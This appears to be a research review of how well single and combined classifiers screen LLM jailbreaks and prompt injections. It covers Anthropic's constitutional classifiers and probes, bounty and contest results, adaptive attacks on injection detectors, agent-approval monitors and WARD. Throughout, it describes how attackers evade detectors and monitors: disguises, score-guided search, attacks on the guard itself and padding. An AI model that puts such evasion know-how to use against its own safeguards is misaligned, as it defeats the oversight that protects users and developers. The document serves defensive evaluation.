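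The experiment on panel size compares BAGEL with the original Prompt Guard 2. A harder test would compare it with a single copy trained on all nine collections. In a study of text-message spam, Salman and colleagues found that one model trained on every disguise could catch more messages with look-alike letters than an ensemble, with fewer false alarms. Retraining a single 86-million-parameter model on old and new attacks together would take longer than adding a member, but the developer would then run only one model on each prompt.

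## Anthropic's combined jailbreak classifiers

None of the three projects behind those small ensembles compared the vote with its strongest member at a fixed false-alarm rate, or let attackers adapt to it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made that comparison on a fixed set of attacks and has paid people to attack the finished system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that averages the scores of two very different classifiers. The paper is probably the best published case for combining classifiers. The screen looks only for jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

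### The first version

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version, which combined an input classifier that checked the user's prompt with an output classifier that checked the model's reply as the model wrote it. Either could stop the conversation, so this was a flag-if-any rule, although each classifier checked a different text. A language model generated the training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

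Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question on the forbidden subject. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of trying, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version stopped over 95% of machine-written jailbreaks, against 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

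For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a model guarded by its classifiers. The company's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and gave participants automatic grades for their answers, which made their task easier than a real attacker's would be.

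### Reading the prompt and the reply together

The two-member design proved weak against some later jailbreaks, in which neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful by itself. A flag-if-any rule could not catch these because neither member had enough evidence to flag them. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both members with one "exchange" classifier, which judges the prompt first and then each new stretch of the reply in the context of the whole conversation.

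Anthropic compared the old pair of classifiers with the exchange classifier by paying people to attack both. A method counted as a serious failure if it got at least six of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Both designs used thresholds that refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Attackers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

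A single classifier did better than two at the same refusal rate, although it cost about 50% more to run. The numbers are small, however. If the designs were equally robust, luck would produce a split at least this favourable to the single classifier about a quarter of the time. The two designs also protected different Claude models, which the researchers thought made little difference.

### Cascades and votes

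To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the large one, an arrangement called a cascade. The small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the large one, which makes the final classification.

The system blocks a conversation only if both stages flag it, so the cascade follows a unanimous rule, as Chrome's phishing filter did. The second classifier can't catch an attack that the first has let through, whereas in a vote every member judges every text and one can catch what another misses.

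Suppose the large classifier alone misses 5% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless texts. The small one has a very loose threshold, so it misses 1% of attacks but flags 10% of harmless texts. Together they miss between 5% and 6% of attacks and flag at most 0.1% of harmless texts. The cascade can't catch more attacks than the large classifier does alone at the same threshold. Its main benefit is that the large classifier has to check far fewer texts.

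Anthropic's small classifier uses about a third as much compute per conversation as the large one. Running the small one on all traffic and the large one on a tenth of it therefore takes 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, of the compute needed to run the large one on all traffic. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier exchange classifier, but a more efficient large classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself.

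Attackers found five serious failures in 569,000 attempts on the cascade, a rate almost identical to the exchange classifier's. None of the five was a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system with substantial effort and automated tools. The absence of universal jailbreaks in a bounty is therefore weaker evidence of security than it may appear.

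### A probe on the model's activations

The next design replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A probe gives each activation a fixed weight and adds them up:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A linear spam filter uses the same kind of formula, with words in place of activations.

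The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. For an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In an earlier post, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

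The probe is difficult to train because each training conversation has only one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token while the reply is still incomplete. A harmful conversation may begin just like a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared beginning.

The researchers made two changes. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a flag. They also weighted the training penalty at each position t by

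exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at that position and the sum runs over all positions. If a conversation has only two positions, with scores of −3 and 2, the second gets over 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless without penalty, even if the conversation later turns harmful. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm. Both changes reduced the share of attacks that got through, and the two together worked best.

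### The ensemble against each member

Cunningham and colleagues then tested weighted votes between pairs of classifiers. A vote combines the members' scores as

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

The scores are logits, or log odds, which can take any positive or negative value and are zero when a classifier rates harm and harmlessness equally likely.

The test set had about 7,000 conversations from people trying to get harmful information about weapons. None came from attackers whose conversations were used for training. An attack counted as successful if the reply was harmful and the screen never flagged it. The researchers set each classifier and each pair to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons of a weighted vote with its members at the same refusal rate.

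The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, and the large external classifier did slightly better. Combining their votes did substantially better than either alone. Combining the votes of the large and small external classifiers did only modestly better than either one alone, despite taking more compute.

The researchers chose α for each pair on the same attacks they used for the test, which favours the votes. Since α = 1 or α = 0 gives one of the members alone, a search over the full range can't do worse than the stronger member. But equal weights did nearly as well as the best α for the probe and the large classifier, so the search can't explain most of that pair's gain.

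A more serious limitation is that the test used a fixed set of attacks. If the attackers were trying to get past external classifiers, as in the earlier bounty campaigns, their attacks would tend to be ones that such classifiers miss. The probe would then look more useful than it would against someone trying to fool both the probe and the external classifier.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, even though their refusal rates on WildChat were equal. Chemists and biologists might therefore notice a difference that hardly shows up in general conversation.

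### The final design

The final system is a cascade with a vote in its second stage. The probe scores every conversation, and if the score passes a loose threshold, the large external classifier scores it too. The system then computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

and stops the reply if the result is too high. Suppose, with invented thresholds, that the external classifier joins in when the probe's score exceeds −1, and that the system blocks a final score above 1:

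| Probe score | Classifier score | Final score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 5 (if it ran) | none | Allowed, because the classifier never runs |
| 0 | 4 | 1.80 | Blocked |
| 3 | −2 | 0.75 | Allowed |
| 3 | 0 | 1.65 | Blocked |

In the first row, a full vote would have given 1.15 and blocked the reply. The cascade gives up that protection to save computation. In the third row, the classifier's confident "harmless" score cancels the probe's "harmful" score, which is possible because logits have no lower limit.

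An attacker can therefore get through by evading either stage, so the system is only as hard to evade as the easier stage. A conversation gets through if its probe score stays below the first threshold, however the external classifier would have scored it. But that threshold is strict for an attacker. In a month's trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, while the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. To avoid the second stage, a request for weapons information has to keep its probe score below a level that about one in eighteen ordinary conversations exceed, and the score has to stay below that level throughout the reply.

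The system uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade of two external classifiers. This is the expected ratio if the probe adds no compute and the large classifier runs on 5.5% of traffic, since 0.43 / 0.055 is about 8. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

### What human attackers found

The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack by people who could see whether their attempts worked and revise them. They found one serious failure, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The four systems compare as follows, with the first version's computing cost set to 100:

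| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and exchange classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

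The last system has the lowest failure rate, but one failure is too few to show that it is more robust than the others. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 failures on average. Even its lead over the first design would occur by luck about 15% of the time if the two were equally robust.

The final system also refused more real traffic than the cascade did (0.050% against 0.036%), so any advantage could come partly from stricter screening. It also protected a newer model, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards after the first two campaigns. The live attacks are good evidence that the combined system is hard to beat, but nobody ran the same campaign against the probe alone or the large classifier alone with the final settings.

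Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first version, for which the 2025 paper reported 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the table's reconstruction of the first version, which refused 0.073%. The saving in computing is much clearer, at more than 95%.

### Why this combination might work

The probe and the external classifier were trained on largely the same examples, but the probe uses the protected model's activations, while the external classifier is a separate language model that processes the text. The Singapore judges, by contrast, all read the same conversation and filled in the same form. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and the external classifier's rankings of jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers. That fits the earlier finding that shared misses limit what a vote can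 gain, although a correlation between rankings is only a rough guide to how often two members miss the same attack.

The two members are also about equally strong, which was not true of many disappointing ensembles. Probes are not always this good, and the one Alotaibi and Ahmed tested missed nearly all the attacks.

Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. This is plausible, but the red-teaming didn't test it separately. The attackers had no access to the activations or the probe's weights, so unlike someone attacking a screen built from public classifiers, they couldn't practise on a copy. The red-teaming result might not hold for a probe on a freely downloadable model.

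Jailbreakers also need a useful answer, and a disguise that hides a request from both classifiers may stop the model from answering it well. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right without a disguise, 49% with one of them and 32.3% with the other. This drop in accuracy makes evasion harder even if the classifiers share weaknesses. But the drop varied a lot between the two disguises, and the researchers expect attackers to find others that reduce accuracy less.

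The combined classifiers work only if the surrounding software does. During the first round of attacks, one apparently universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply.

### Changes during 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic extended the design to cyberattacks for a more capable model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which a probe screens all traffic, and its output and a trained language model's together determine what to block. The description gives no weights and no results for the probe or the language model alone.

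The screens now cover most requests about biology and chemistry as well as offensive hacking, so they affect far more people. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. A flagged request usually goes to a weaker model instead of being refused, so false alarms are less annoying and the company can accept more of them.

A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made faster progress. Its testers had a jailbreak for single questions about hacking within a few hours, and after about two more days they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. They had not reliably completed long tasks by the release. The institute warned that its interim results don't measure how robust these safeguards are relative to others.

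Soon afterwards, researchers at Amazon reported another way past the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. As with the retrained spam filters, a high block rate on a known technique doesn't show how well the classifier will block the next one. The company says it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small evasion gets only those requests through. This "safety margin" depends on where the threshold is set, so a single classifier could have one too.

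False alarms have since fallen in at least biology. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that an update had cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. The newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2 still run classifiers on every request, according to Anthropic's support pages.

### Harmful content and prompt injection

These results are weak evidence of how well the same classifiers would catch prompt injection, because the original system screens for information about weapons, and an injected request to forward private mail contains none.

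Anthropic measures jailbreaks and prompt injection separately. The June system card reports how well the underlying model resists prompt injection on its own, without the new classifiers or any voting. On one collection of attacks known to work on several models, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time.

The very low refusal rate may not carry over to prompt injection either. Few people ask a chatbot about anything close to nerve agents, so a screen for that subject can ignore nearly all ordinary traffic. But emails and web pages are full of harmless instructions, such as "reply by Friday", and an injection screen has to distinguish these from instructions meant to hijack the assistant.

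Disguise may also weaken a prompt injection less than it weakens a request for weapons information. A jailbreaker needs a long, accurate technical answer, while an attacker using injection may need the model to forward only one message, which it could do even if the disguise made it much worse at chemistry.

The design could still be useful if a developer trained a probe and an external classifier on injection examples and combined their scores in the same way. AEGIS already uses a model's internal signals to detect injection. An exchange classifier could also compare the user's request with what the assistant is about to do, which is impossible for a screen that reads only the incoming email.

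## Prompt-injection detectors against adaptive attackers, alone and combined

Anthropic let people attack its combined screen, but only with jailbreaks. Other researchers have run adaptive attacks on prompt-injection detectors, mostly one at a time, though in one large contest people also attacked several defences at once.

### Four detectors and 800 tries

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences. Four of these are detectors: Meta's Prompt Guard, Protect AI's detector, PIGuard and Google's commercial Model Armor. BAGEL's nine members are copies of a model from the same family as Prompt Guard.

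They tested the detectors on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an assistant works with simulated email, chat and travel tools and comes across an attacker's instruction in what it reads. The attacker was an automated search with query access. After each try it saw the assistant's response, whether the detector had flagged the text and how confident the detector was, and it could try up to 800 times per case. An attack succeeded if the assistant did what the attacker wanted. The table gives the share of cases in which the search succeeded, with the median number of tries for those successes in brackets:

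| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% (13) | 75% (58) | 100% (14) | 96% (37) |
| Prompt Guard | 94% (21) | 75% (45) | 99% (22) | 95% (53.5) |
| Protect AI | 90% (30) | 81% (81) | 94% (22) | 94% (61) |
| Model Armor | 90% (22) | 56% (76) | 82% (22) | 82% (70) |
| PIGuard | 71% (46) | 49% (82) | 61% (45) | 64% (93) |

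(The Protect AI row leaves out some attack tasks that the detector made impossible, which may be why its figure for GPT-5 Mini is higher than the one for no detector.)

Prompt Guard made almost no difference. PIGuard did best, but the search still succeeded in about 50% to 70% of cases. PIGuard looked much better against AgentDojo's own fixed attack, which worked on Gemini 30% of the time with no detector and never with PIGuard.

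PIGuard's resistance also came with many false alarms. Gemini completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a detector and 39% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep their limited robustness if developers tuned them to an acceptable false-alarm rate. Strictness can't fully explain PIGuard's resistance, though, because Protect AI's detector also brought Gemini down to 39% and stopped far fewer attacks.

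This attacker had an unusual advantage because it could see the detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing an assistant would not. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which people succeeded without seeing the score. It had over 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes, and entrants weren't told whether a defence was in place. In the 29 scenarios that both the entrants and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares many people with a single run of a program, but the best individual who tried all 29 also beat the search, with 75%.

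### The claim about stacked detectors

Nasr and colleagues write that stacking detectors doesn't solve the problem, and that their attacks got through "even when multiple guardrails are combined". But they published no success rate for two detectors together. They describe testing each defence in isolation, and each challenge in their contest paired one defence with one model.

The closest they came was putting a detector in front of a hardened model. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers trained to resist prompt injection, so the last two columns of the table show what hardening adds to each detector. Hardening hardly changed how often the search eventually succeeded. With PIGuard, the rate was 61% for ordinary Llama and 64% for SecAlign, a difference well within chance for 80 cases. But the search needed two to three times as many tries against SecAlign, for example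 70 instead of 22 with Model Armor.

A second layer of defence can therefore slow an attack without making it much less likely to succeed eventually. That would help a developer who can limit the number of tries. It doesn't show how well a vote among detectors would work, since a hardened model isn't one of the voting detectors.

### A contest with a combined defence

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which people could attack a combination of defenses. The 839 entrants made 461,640 attempts on a simulated email assistant. Each played a stranger whose email had to make the assistant send a message its user had not asked for.

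The contestants knew which defence they faced and broadly how it worked. After each attempt they learned whether the email had escaped detection and whether the assistant had acted on it, but they saw no scores. Failed attempts carried no penalty. There were four separate defences:

- Prompt Shield, a commercial text classifier from Microsoft.
- TaskTracker, a linear probe that measures how a language model's activations change when it reads the emails.
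- An LLM judge.
- Spotlighting, which marks the emails as data and tells the assistant not to follow instructions in them. It is not a screen.

The combination used a flag-if-any rule. On the level where contestants had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, the share of teams that eventually succeeded was:

| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Text classifier | 60.0% |
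| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% |
| All combined | 16.6% |

Among the teams that tried each defence, the share that beat the combination was about half the share that beat the judge, its strongest part. The numbers of teams were probably small. For example, the rates would fit 7 of 22 teams beating the judge and 3 of 18 beating the combination. With those numbers, luck alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the combination nearly a quarter of the time. Teams also chose which levels to attempt, so if mainly the best ones tried the combination, it was stronger than the figures suggest.

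Some of the advantage may not come from combining screens. The list of defences suggests that the combination included spotlighting, but according to an appendix, only the spotlighting levels used it in this phase.

Averaged over all levels, successful teams made 89 attempts before first beating the text classifier, 159 before beating TaskTracker and 506 before beating the judge. These averages exclude teams that never succeeded, and a few very persistent teams raise them.

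### The second phase

Abdelnabi and colleagues then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase, which drew 90,916 of the attempts. They updated the classifier, built TaskTracker on newer models, rewrote the judge's prompt and added a blocklist of earlier attacks. A leaderboard from this phase shows how many teams had solved each version of the easiest retrieval task:

| Defence | Phi-3 as the assistant | GPT-4o-mini as the assistant |
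| --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier | 23 | 6 |
| TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 13 | 3 |
| LLM judge | 6 | 3 |
| All combined | 3 | 0 |

By the end of the phase, still nobody had got past the combination with GPT-4o-mini. The counts are again small, but the result is in the same direction as in the first phase, and this time people were adapting to the combination itself. Together, the two phases are the best evidence so far that a flag-if-any combination can be harder to evade with a prompt injection than its strongest part.

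They don't show this at an equal false-alarm rate. On 1,000 real workplace emails from the Enron collection, the judge flagged 5.0% and the detectors together flagged 10.0%. The judge returns only a yes or no, so a developer can't raise its rate to 10% by adjusting a threshold. The developer would have to rewrite its prompt, and nobody knows how many teams would have beaten the looser version.

### Which attacks the judge and the probe both missed

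The contest left behind a large collection of attacks, and Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors on the 25,323 first-phase texts that had made the assistant try to send a message. The contestants had aimed these attacks at many different defences, so for any one detector this is closer to a static test:

| Detectors, flag-if-any | Attacks caught |
| --- | --- |
| Text classifier | 60.4% |
| TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 88.1% |
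| LLM judge | 99.4% |
| Judge and text classifier | 99.6% |
| Judge and TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 99.7% |
| Judge, text classifier and two versions of TaskTracker | 99.8% |

The text classifier is a poor detector on its own but useful in combination with the judge. Adding it would cut the judge's misses by about a third and leave the false-alarm rate at 5.0%, because the classifier flagged none of the 1,000 Enron emails. This small gain depends on the classifier behaving the same way at the threshold used for the replay.

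The judge and TaskTracker work in very different ways, but their misses overlap. If their misses were independent, about 0.07% of the attacks would have got past both (0.6% × 11.9%). About 0.3% did, so roughly half of the attacks that got past the judge also got past TaskTracker.

The strongest detector also changed between the phases, from the judge to TaskTracker. On the 3,688 comparable attacks from the second phase, the judge caught 96.5% and TaskTracker 99.8%. A developer who had set the weights from first-phase results would have weighted the judge most heavily in the second phase too.

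### Evading the detector and still steering the assistant

An attacker must both evade the detector and get the assistant to follow the injected instructions, and the contest suggests that these goals conflict. In the first phase, the assistant tried to send a message in response to about 19% of the emails that a detector flagged, but only 4% of those that escaped detection. Fewer than 1% of all attempts succeeded completely.

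Some of the undetected emails were harmless tests that contestants sent to learn how a defence behaved, which exaggerates the difference. The figures still fit the idea that a disguise good enough to fool a detector often hides the instruction from the assistant too. Each added detector restricts the disguise further, as long as that detector can block the text by itself.

### Players who had already beaten each part

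A password game gives a more direct comparison between a combination and its parts. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes how 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts to chatbots guarding a password. The players were the chatbots' own users, so most of their attacks resemble jailbreaks more than prompt injections.

Three levels of the game each had one main defence: a check for certain words, a language model that looked for malicious behaviour, or a long set of instructions telling the chatbot to protect the password. A later level combined all three under a flag-if-any rule. Everyone who reached it had already beaten each defence separately, yet only 2.9% to 6.4% of them beat the combination, depending on the chatbot's task.

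Some players probably lost interest before they ran out of ideas, and the combination would refuse more harmless requests. But if one disguise usually worked on every part, it would be hard to explain a success rate of around 5% among people who had all beaten every part.

Pfister and colleagues also resubmitted the last prompt of each session to all three defences. All three blocked only 14.5% of these prompts. The figure understates how much the defences agree, because many of these prompts had just got a player past one of them.

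They then searched every way of combining the three verdicts, scoring each by how many attacks it stopped and how many harmless requests it let through. The best rule depended on how much the developer cared about each goal, and it often fell between flagging a prompt when any detector objects and flagging it only when all three do, as a majority vote does. However, this part of the study used static attacks and only 60 harmless prompts, all written to be difficult.

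In *Agent-as-a-Proxy* (2026), monitors that watch AI agents ranked in the same order as the text-message spam filters, though their ranges overlapped. On attacks that nobody had optimised against the ensembles, an ensemble that raised a flag whenever any monitor did missed 3.5%, the best single monitor missed 5.1%, and a majority vote missed 7.5%.

### Signals of different kinds

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, accepts that adaptive attackers can defeat any one detector. But if a screen uses different kinds of signals, an attack has to satisfy several conditions at once, which Munirathinam considers strictly harder than evading a stronger version of one signal.

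The argument fits a rule that flags an input if any detector flags it better than it fits a weighted vote, in which the attacker may be able to ignore some of the conditions. It also doesn't follow that two moderate signals beat one much stronger signal. That depends on the detectors and has to be measured.

Munirathinam's prompt-shield is an open-source screen with 34 detectors. Most are hand-written patterns. Others include a trained classifier, a detector that looks for sudden changes of writing style, and one that uses a method from genetics to compare a text with known attacks. The screen takes the highest confidence any detector reports and adds a bonus, so it works much like flag-if-any. Munirathinam proposes weighting the detectors by past accuracy instead but has not yet built this.

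The first experiments confirmed that single detectors are fragile. An attacker who had read the source code of the genetics-style detector cut its catch from 19 of 20 attacks to none. A different attack did the same to the style detector, which went from 20 of 20 to none. Munirathinam then ran the 20 texts that had beaten the style detector through other parts of the screen:

| Screen | Attacks caught |
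| --- | --- |
| Style detector | 0 of 20 |
| All detectors except the trained classifier | 14 of 20 |
| Trained classifier | 20 of 20 |
| All detectors | 20 of 20 |

The other detectors made up for the one that failed. But the trained classifier caught all 20 by itself, so the experiment can't show that the combination is better than its strongest member. The attacker had also adapted to only one detector, whereas the argument is about an attacker who has to fool all of them together. Munirathinam leaves that experiment for a later version of the paper.

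A further test used 50 business documents that had not been used to design the detectors, 30 of which contained an injected instruction. The style detector caught none of the 30. The screen without its trained classifier caught 22, and its published precision implies that it also flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. That 10% false-alarm rate would be too high for most email. The attacks in this test were also static, not adaptive.

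### Monitors that read different records

Signals can also differ because the members read different things. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, studied twelve language-model monitors that decide whether an AI agent may pay an invoice. Each monitor used one of four small models to check the payment against one of three records: the emailed invoice, the company's own file on the supplier, or the supplier's website.

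Zanolini compared ordinary votes with a rule that approves a payment if the monitors in favour have read at least two different records between them. On new data, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, against 7.4% for the best vote, and the two were equally safe against fraud. Zanolini had planned this comparison before collecting the data. An attacker who optimised against each rule's final decision changed none of the 40 held-out decisions per goal under either rule.

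A simplified case shows why better weights may not be enough. Suppose there are nine monitors, one for each pairing of three models with three records, and an attacker can fool every monitor that uses a particular model or a particular record, which is five of the nine. There are nine ways to choose the model and the record, and each monitor is fooled in five of them. So whatever the weights, the fooled monitors have on average 5/9 of the total weight, and in at least one of the nine cases they have that much or more.

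If that group wrongly approves a fraudulent payment, approval must require more than 5/9 of the weight to stop it. But if the attacker makes the same group reject a correct payment, the other monitors have at most 4/9 of the weight, so the payment fails. No choice of weights and threshold can prevent both errors, but a rule that accounts for which monitors share a model or a record can.

The real monitors were easier to protect against fraud than this, because each attack that made them approve a fraudulent payment fooled only the monitors that read a single record. Attackers could more easily make the monitors block correct payments, and after one such attack, only monitors that read the same record still voted to approve. No rule for combining the twelve monitors' votes could then be both safe against fraud and reliable in approving correct payments in the worst case. Adding a simple program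 that compares the payment's details with the company's file solved the problem for the attacks tested.

The classifiers in a prompt-injection screen usually all read the same email, so a developer can't get this benefit just by changing how they vote.

### Attacks carried over to other models

Abdelnabi and colleagues also measured transfer between language models by replaying attacks from their contest, unchanged, on models the contest had not used. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on Meta SecAlign and 23% on GPT-5 with extended reasoning.

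*CounterSteer* (2026) reports much lower transfer to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Only 7% of the replayed attacks worked with the contest's warnings to the assistant in place, and 25% worked without them. Attacks that contestants had developed against the detectors had almost no effect on a new model. But the attacks that transferred to gpt-oss and those that transferred to Qwen3-30B, an unrelated model, overlapped far more than chance would explain.

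These figures measure whether an attack can steer another assistant, not whether it can fool another detector, but they add to the evidence that unrelated models share some weaknesses.

A low transfer rate is also weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker who adapts to it. Meta SecAlign let through under 5% of the fixed-template attacks in older benchmarks and 32% of the contest attacks. When Nasr and colleagues attacked it directly, they succeeded in 96% of cases. The tasks differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

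### One guard trained on attacks against guards

A developer can also put the effort into one detector. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to screen web pages for AI agents that browse. They gave it about 177,000 examples, then added attacks that try to persuade the detector itself to report a page as harmless. Finally, over several rounds, an automated attacker searched for texts that got past the detector, and they trained the detector on those texts.

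Cao and colleagues tested WARD on five collections of malicious pages with new attacks on the guard hidden in the page's code. They compared it with WebAgentGuard, an earlier guard without this hardening, and with a version of WARD that had skipped the training on guard attacks:

| Test collection | WebAgentGuard (8 billion parameters) | WARD without guard-attack training (0.8 billion) | WARD (0.8 billion) |
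| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WARD-Test | 22.9% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Popup | 54.8% | 83.0% | 100% |
| EIA | 26.8% | 35.2% | 100% |
| VPI | 51.3% | 62.8% | 100% |
| WASP | 37.6% | 38.1% | 100% |

WARD achieved this while flagging only 0.26% of the steps an agent took on ordinary sites, compared with 13.1% for WebAgentGuard. The result resembles the one for text-message spam, where training one model on the disguises helped more than adding models without that training to a vote.

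These attacks were fixed in advance and were of the same general kind as the ones WARD had trained on. Cao and colleagues therefore also used adaptive attacks from another research group's test, on tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. These adaptive attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Prompt Guard, 46% against DataSentinel (another injection detector) and 3% against WARD. But the false-alarm figure comes from web browsing and might differ for these documents.

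In Cao and colleagues' own adaptive test of WARD, the attacker had up to ten tries per page and succeeded on at most 5.6% of pages. With five tries, the limit during training, it succeeded on almost none. Attackers in the other studies made many more tries. Nasr and colleagues' search typically needed 45 to 93 tries to get past PIGuard when it succeeded, and the teams that beat the LLM judge in the email contest had failed about 500 times first. WARD might hold up just as well against an attacker that persistent, but the rise in successful attacks between five and ten tries is a reason to test this. Cao and colleagues compared WARD only with other single guards, so it is also unknown whether a vote among several hardened guards would be harder to evade than WARD alone.

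## Where the comparison with spam and phishing filters holds and where it fails

Designers of spam filters have some twenty years of experience with people who write text to get past a classifier. Prompt injection attackers work in much the same way, so a good deal of that experience applies to them. But email filters also use a lot of evidence from outside the text, and they protect a human reader, who can delete a bad message instead of obeying it.

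### What carries over

Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers sent test messages to learn which words a filter tolerated. Entrants in the email-assistant contest also probed the defences they faced, sometimes with harmless emails. Probing works only if the attacker can see the result. Attackers usually can't see it when they email someone else's assistant, and nor can spammers when they write to someone else's inbox, but both can open an account with the same provider and send test messages to themselves.

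Visible scores make this practice much more efficient, as they did for the people who copied Proofpoint's filter and for Nasr and colleagues' automated search. An attacker with a copy of the screen, like the researchers who reverse-engineered Chrome's phishing filter, doesn't need replies.

Some injection screens also resemble spam filters in construction. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, describe a set of hand-written rules that add and subtract points, much like SpamAssassin's tests. These are some of them:

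| Sign in the text | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Attempt to override earlier instructions | 3.6 |
| Imitation of a system or developer message | 3.1 |
| Encoding or other disguise | 2.8 |
| Harmful subject | 0.9 |
| Research, teaching or defensive context | −1.2 |
| Discussion of prompt injection itself | −1.0 |
| Length over 320 tokens | −0.6 |

Some combinations add extra points. A text that contains both an attempt to override instructions and a disguise gets 3.6 points for the override attempt, 2.8 for the disguise and 2.0 for the combination, for a total of 8.4.

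SpamAssassin's developers worried that spammers would deliberately trigger tests that subtract points. Akinrele and Gowda guard against this by cancelling the two deductions for context if the text shows signs of an override, a disguise or a harmful subject. The deduction for length has no such condition, so an attacker can always get it by padding the text, although it is only 0.6 points.

They also combined these rules with RoBERTa, a small language model that they had trained as a detector, using logistic regression to set the weights. This is close to a weighted vote, and they report results at a fixed false-alarm rate. With 1% of harmless texts flagged, the share of attacks caught was:

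| Test texts | RoBERTa alone | RoBERTa with rules | DeBERTa alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the same sources as the training texts | 55% | 56% | 74% |
| Harmful requests from new sources | 44% | 46% | 34% |
| Injections, with harmless texts that resemble them | 11% | 28% | 35% |
| Injections from a larger new collection | 10% | 12% | 10% |

Adding the rules helped RoBERTa on all four sets, but usually by only one or two percentage points. The large gain on the third set disappears if the developer accepts more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, RoBERTa alone caught 57% of the attacks and the combination caught 53%. DeBERTa, a different language model trained on the same texts, beat the combination on two of the four sets without any rules. The tests did not include attacks adapted to either design.

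The figures for the first three sets are rough. The first set contains only 40 harmless texts, so a false-alarm rate of 1% allows no false alarms, and the next two sets allow three each. One oddly worded harmless text can therefore change the catch rate a lot.

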